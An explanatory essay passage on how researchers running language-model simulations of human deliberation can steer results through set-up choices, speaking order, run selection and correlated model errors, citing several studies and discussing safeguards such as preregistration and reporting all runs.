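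Even counting how many groups agree requires a decision about how to treat silent members. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, analysed 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle by text. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. The share of groups that ended in full agreement was 24 per cent if silent members were counted as keeping their original answers, and 57 per cent if only people who had posted were counted.

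We can define the simulator's influence as the range of endpoints these choices can reach. If every reasonable set-up ends between 0.62 and 0.66 on a scale of support from 0 to 1, the simulator can move the result by at most 0.04. If set-ups end anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, the simulator can choose which side wins. The range depends on which set-ups count as reasonable, since someone with complete freedom could instruct the agents to reach a particular conclusion. Even a narrow range matters if it includes the point at which a decision changes.

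### How wide the range can be

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, Cummins (2025) measured such a range for a simpler task, in which models filled in questionnaires as particular people would. The first study used 85 real people's answers about whether the world is just and about their feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. Cummins varied the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of information about each person, and whether the questions came together or separately. These choices gave 252 set-ups that a researcher could in principle defend.

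The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people, and from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. Some of this spread reflects the small sample, because the correlations in two random halves of the real group typically differed by 0.24. But the range was just as wide among set-ups with the models' randomness set to zero, so random variation in their output is unlikely to be the main cause.

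Simulated deliberations can be just as sensitive. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. They gave 498 agents the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real survey respondents, and placed them in groups of six. They ran the simulation with each of six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

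Among real participants who took a side, 59 per cent favoured resuming construction at the end. The simulations ended with between 31 and 49 per cent in favour, so all six models had a majority for stopping. In a version where the researchers told each agent which side the real respondent had originally taken, five of the six models ended with a majority for resuming.

That small addition to the instructions reversed the simulated recommendation. It also brought the results closer to the real poll, but Jang and colleagues found that this was mostly because the agents took the side they were told to take. Someone running the simulation who saw only the final percentages might have concluded that the new instructions made the discussion more realistic.

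### Selecting among runs

Even if all the settings stay the same, endpoints can vary by chance, so the simulator also influences the result by choosing how many runs to do and which to report. Suppose endpoints follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. A simulator who runs the process once will typically miss the mean by about 0.04, in a random direction. A simulator who runs it 100 times and reports the most favourable endpoint will, on average, beat the mean by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.125.

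Running a simulation many times can make an unlikely result very likely to appear at least once. Suppose the average endpoint is 0.4, a proposal needs 0.5 to pass, and it passes in about 2 per cent of runs. The chance that it passes at least once in 100 runs is about 90 per cent.

Small, unsystematic path dependence does little harm when nobody can choose between runs, but it gives anyone who can choose influence over the reported result. Organisers can't hold a citizens' assembly 100 times and publish their favourite result, but repeating a simulation is easy. This selection can be unintentional, as when a researcher reruns a simulation whenever the result looks odd and stops when it looks sensible.

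A simulator can gain even more by saving a discussion partway through and rerunning only the next stage. Suppose a discussion has five stages, each of which shifts the endpoint by an independent and lasting amount, and the endpoints of complete runs still have a standard deviation of 0.05. The simulator runs each stage 20 times and continues from the most favourable version. The average gain is about 0.21, and the process uses as much computing as 20 complete runs. The gains from each stage add up because early differences last. If later stages cancelled them, only the selection in the final stage would matter.

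The simulator could instead average the same 100 complete runs to reduce the effect of chance. The result would usually be within 0.01 of the true average for that set-up. Repetition can make a simulation more accurate or easier to manipulate, depending on whether the simulator reports all the runs.

### Speaking order among language models

Researchers can repeat a debate between the same language models with only the speaking order changed. Xu, Hooi and Qiao did this in *When Order Matters* (September 2026), using ten pairs of models, each with a stronger and a weaker member, and about 800 multiple-choice questions, many in graduate-level science. Two copies of the weaker model and one of the stronger debated each question for four rounds, and the majority answer won.

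The researchers looked at questions on which the two models disagreed when answering alone and the group then adopted one of their answers. The stronger model's answer won 79.8 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 58.8 per cent when it spoke last. The groups' overall accuracy changed much less, from 68.8 to 66.4 per cent. This is good evidence that order affects whose answer prevails, and it fits the models of human discussion in which the first speaker has extra influence. But the stronger model always faced two identical opponents, so the effect may be a different size in more varied groups.

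Personality instructions also changed how often each model won. When the stronger model spoke last, instructions to be disagreeable raised its share of wins by 9.6 percentage points, and instructions to be agreeable lowered it by 11.1. A person who writes vivid personas for some simulated participants and bland ones for others may therefore influence the outcome without mentioning the question under discussion.

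Order seems to matter less by the end of some political debates. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent gave opening statements, debated for ten rounds and gave closing statements. Another model rated their attitudes from 1 to 7. The researchers tried all six speaking orders and found that order significantly affected average attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence.

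The effect appeared mainly in the opening statements and first rounds. All the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be similar whichever agent had spoken first, although Bandaru and colleagues report no separate test of the final attitudes.

Early differences seem to fade here, but the exchange of arguments may not be the cause. In the study's main debates, Republican agents usually moved towards the Democrats, while Democratic and neutral agents stayed near their starting positions. Bandaru and colleagues suggest that the models' training may explain this shift. A bias that pulls every debate towards the same position would reduce the effect of speaking order, much as the Balancing Process brings every urn back to one half. The person running the simulation would then affect the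 outcome more by choosing the model than by choosing who speaks first.

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that reversing the order in debates between two AI agents did not significantly change their confidence or how often they reached agreement. The agents had different personas and opposing initial judgments, and they discussed who was more to blame in 131 everyday moral conflicts. Each debate lasted up to five turns. The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

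Those tests did not cover which side won. If whoever spoke first persuaded the other speaker in 60 per cent of debates, swapping the order would leave the rate of agreement the same but change many verdicts. The result is therefore weak evidence that speaking order leaves moral conclusions unchanged.

In Kikuta's travel-planning program, three agents, all using the model Qwen3.5-9B, took turns proposing plans and voting on them. Kikuta ran each of 150 meetings three times, so that each agent occupied every speaking position. When the agents' preferences were mixed or in conflict, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than proposals from the first. Position made no significant difference when preferences matched.

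Kikuta suggests that later speakers could use what earlier proposals and votes had revealed about the others' preferences. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after that agent had asked the others for input. In Xu and colleagues' debates, by contrast, the first speaker gave an answer that could influence everyone else's reasoning. A person simulating a deliberation can't just assume a first-speaker advantage and correct for it, because whether speaking first helps or hurts depends on the task and the rules.

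Most convergence may also happen too early for a longer discussion to help. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from different providers to judge whether pieces of computer code were correct. They first judged alone, then saw one another's verdicts and reasons in three rounds of debate. On the 291 pieces with usable answers throughout, unanimous verdicts rose as follows:

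| Stage | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Before debate | 39.5% |
| After round 1 | 95.2% |
| After round 2 | 98.6% |
| After round 3 | 99.3% |

The first round accounted for 93 per cent of the rise. Accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent. Before the debate, two-thirds of the majority's 24 mistakes had at least one dissenter. After the third round, all 22 remaining mistakes were unanimous, so disagreement no longer showed which verdicts to doubt.

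Much of this agreement did not require debate. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without seeing any other verdicts, the rise in unanimity was about 80 per cent as large as in the full debate. When Shu instead showed them randomly generated verdicts from invented colleagues, about 90 per cent of the models' changes were towards the majority shown. Someone who simulates a deliberation and displays a vote count may therefore influence the group's conclusion, even if the count contains no information.

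These percentages probably overstate agreement on harder cases. Shu had to exclude more than half of the original 600 pieces of code because at least one model failed to give a readable verdict in some round, and those pieces had caused more disagreement at the start.

### Why agreement between runs can mislead

Suppose someone uses one model to simulate a deliberation 100 times, varying the speaking order and the participants, and always gets the same conclusion. This shows that the conclusion is stable for that model under those variations. It is much weaker evidence that people would reach the same conclusion, because copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

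Jang and colleagues simulated discussions of Korean environmental and family policy in groups of six agents. Each group started with all its agents on one side, all on the other, or evenly split. On six of seven questions, the groups finished close together whatever their starting composition. Agents that couldn't see anyone else's contributions ended up with nearly the same positions on average. The shared endpoint probably came mostly from the model, since agents reached it without a particular starting majority or an exchange of arguments.

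That endpoint also differed from Korean public opinion on five of the seven questions. This alone doesn't show that the simulation was wrong, because real people might also have changed their minds after deliberating. The nuclear poll is a stronger test because its participants actually deliberated, and all six models ended on the opposite side from them.

Models also agree more readily than people do. Shao created an agent for every member of the 100 human groups and gave it that person's original answer to the puzzle of which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had taken part in the discussion, 51 per cent reached full agreement. The matching groups of DeepSeek agents did so 85 per cent of the time in the model's ordinary mode and 96 per cent in its reasoning mode.

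Shao then replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern". Groups in reasoning mode still reached full agreement 99 per cent of the time, but 74 per cent of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer. Someone running the simulation who took agreement as a sign of correctness would have been most confident when the groups were usually wrong.

Using different models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes contain about as much information as this number of independent votes:

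effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. A hundred models with the same correlation would provide only about 2.5. Copies that always erred together would have a correlation of 1, and any number of them would count as one vote. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, but only 90.9 per cent of those verdicts were correct. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

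In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found similar overlap among more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater when models had the same developer, and more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. Switching to more accurate models may therefore make agreement between them less informative.

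These studies could measure shared errors because the questions had correct answers or a clear human majority. Someone simulating idealised reflection about values has no such benchmark. Models might agree because there are good reasons that any careful person would accept, or because they all learned the same preference in training, and counting votes can't distinguish the two.

### What each remedy leaves to the simulator

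Randomising the speaking order prevents the person running the simulation from giving a favoured participant the best position. With three speakers, that person can run all six orders. With twelve, there are about 479 million, so they have to sample and should report every order drawn. They still choose the participants, the materials, the model and how to combine the runs. For example, if half the orders end at 0.2 and half at 0.8, averaging them gives 0.5, a conclusion that no run reached.

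Fixing the procedure in advance also limits selection. Cummins recommends that researchers publish the purpose of a simulation, the set-ups they will consider and the test of success before they see the results. This rules out reporting only the best of 100 runs, if nobody has tried the runs privately first. But the person running the simulation writes the plan, and may already know from similar simulations which settings favour a particular conclusion.

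Cummins suggests choosing the settings that best match one part of a human data set, then checking them on the rest. In the study of 85 people, the set-up that best matched one half gave a correlation of 0.169, compared with 0.165 in the human data. In the other half, it gave −0.02, compared with 0.357. The check went better in a second study of 500 people, where the selected set-up reproduced a pattern of relationships between answers with a correlation of 0.88 in the first half and 0.80 in the new half. Idealised reflection cannot be checked this way, because no human has ever completed it. The person running the simulation would have to choose settings by their own idea of good reasoning, which raises Carlsmith's problem of how to choose an ideal procedure.

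There may also be good reasons to change a plan. In Shao's planned comparison, agents reached full agreement 62 to 72 percentage points more often than people, but much of this gap came from human members who stayed silent. After seeing the data, Shao gave more weight to a fairer comparison, limited to groups in which everyone had spoken, where the gap was 34 to 44 points. But a simulator with a stake in the outcome could find equally respectable reasons for a change that favoured them.

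Publishing the spread of endpoints lets readers see how much the result depends on the set-up. Cummins recommends showing the results of all the plausible set-ups together. The person running the simulation still decides which set-ups are plausible and how many versions of each to include. Agreement among 90 out of 100 set-ups means little if those 90 are small variations on one favourable set of instructions. Whoever uses the results must also turn the spread into a decision.

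A stricter rule is to act only on conclusions that are stable across runs, which is a practical version of the philosophical idea of acting on what all endpoints share. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a pass mark of 0.5, requiring a proposal to pass in about 95 per cent of runs means that the average endpoint must be at least 0.58. This makes it much harder to win by selecting a lucky run, but the person running the simulation still chooses the required percentage, the settings to vary and what happens if no conclusion is stable enough. If the default is to leave things as they are, supporters of change have to meet a higher standard than opponents.

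Stability can also give false confidence, because a conclusion can be tested only against variations someone has thought of. A majority of agents favoured stopping construction of the Korean reactors in all six models, so a test that varied only the model would have found this conclusion stable, even though it depended on whether agents knew their original positions.

People who want different conclusions have a reason to look for such variations. Each side could choose its own settings within agreed limits, run the simulation and publish the most favourable result. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this with a simulated deliberation, but the selection example suggests how it might work. If the average endpoint is 0.7 and each side reports the best of 100 runs for its position, the results should be around 0.58 and 0.83. Both are above 0.5, so even the opponents' chosen run supports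 the proposal. If the average is 0.6, the results should be around 0.48 and 0.73, and the two sides will reach opposite conclusions.

The simulator, or whoever appoints them, still decides who counts as a rival party, which settings the parties may change and how much computing power each receives. A party that can do 10,000 runs gains about 0.19 by selection, compared with 0.125 for one limited to 100. Both parties may overlook people whom neither represents. Still, in the nuclear simulation, supporters of construction would have had a strong reason to try reminding agents of their original positions. Doing so would have revealed the disagreement that testing six models under one set of instructions missed.
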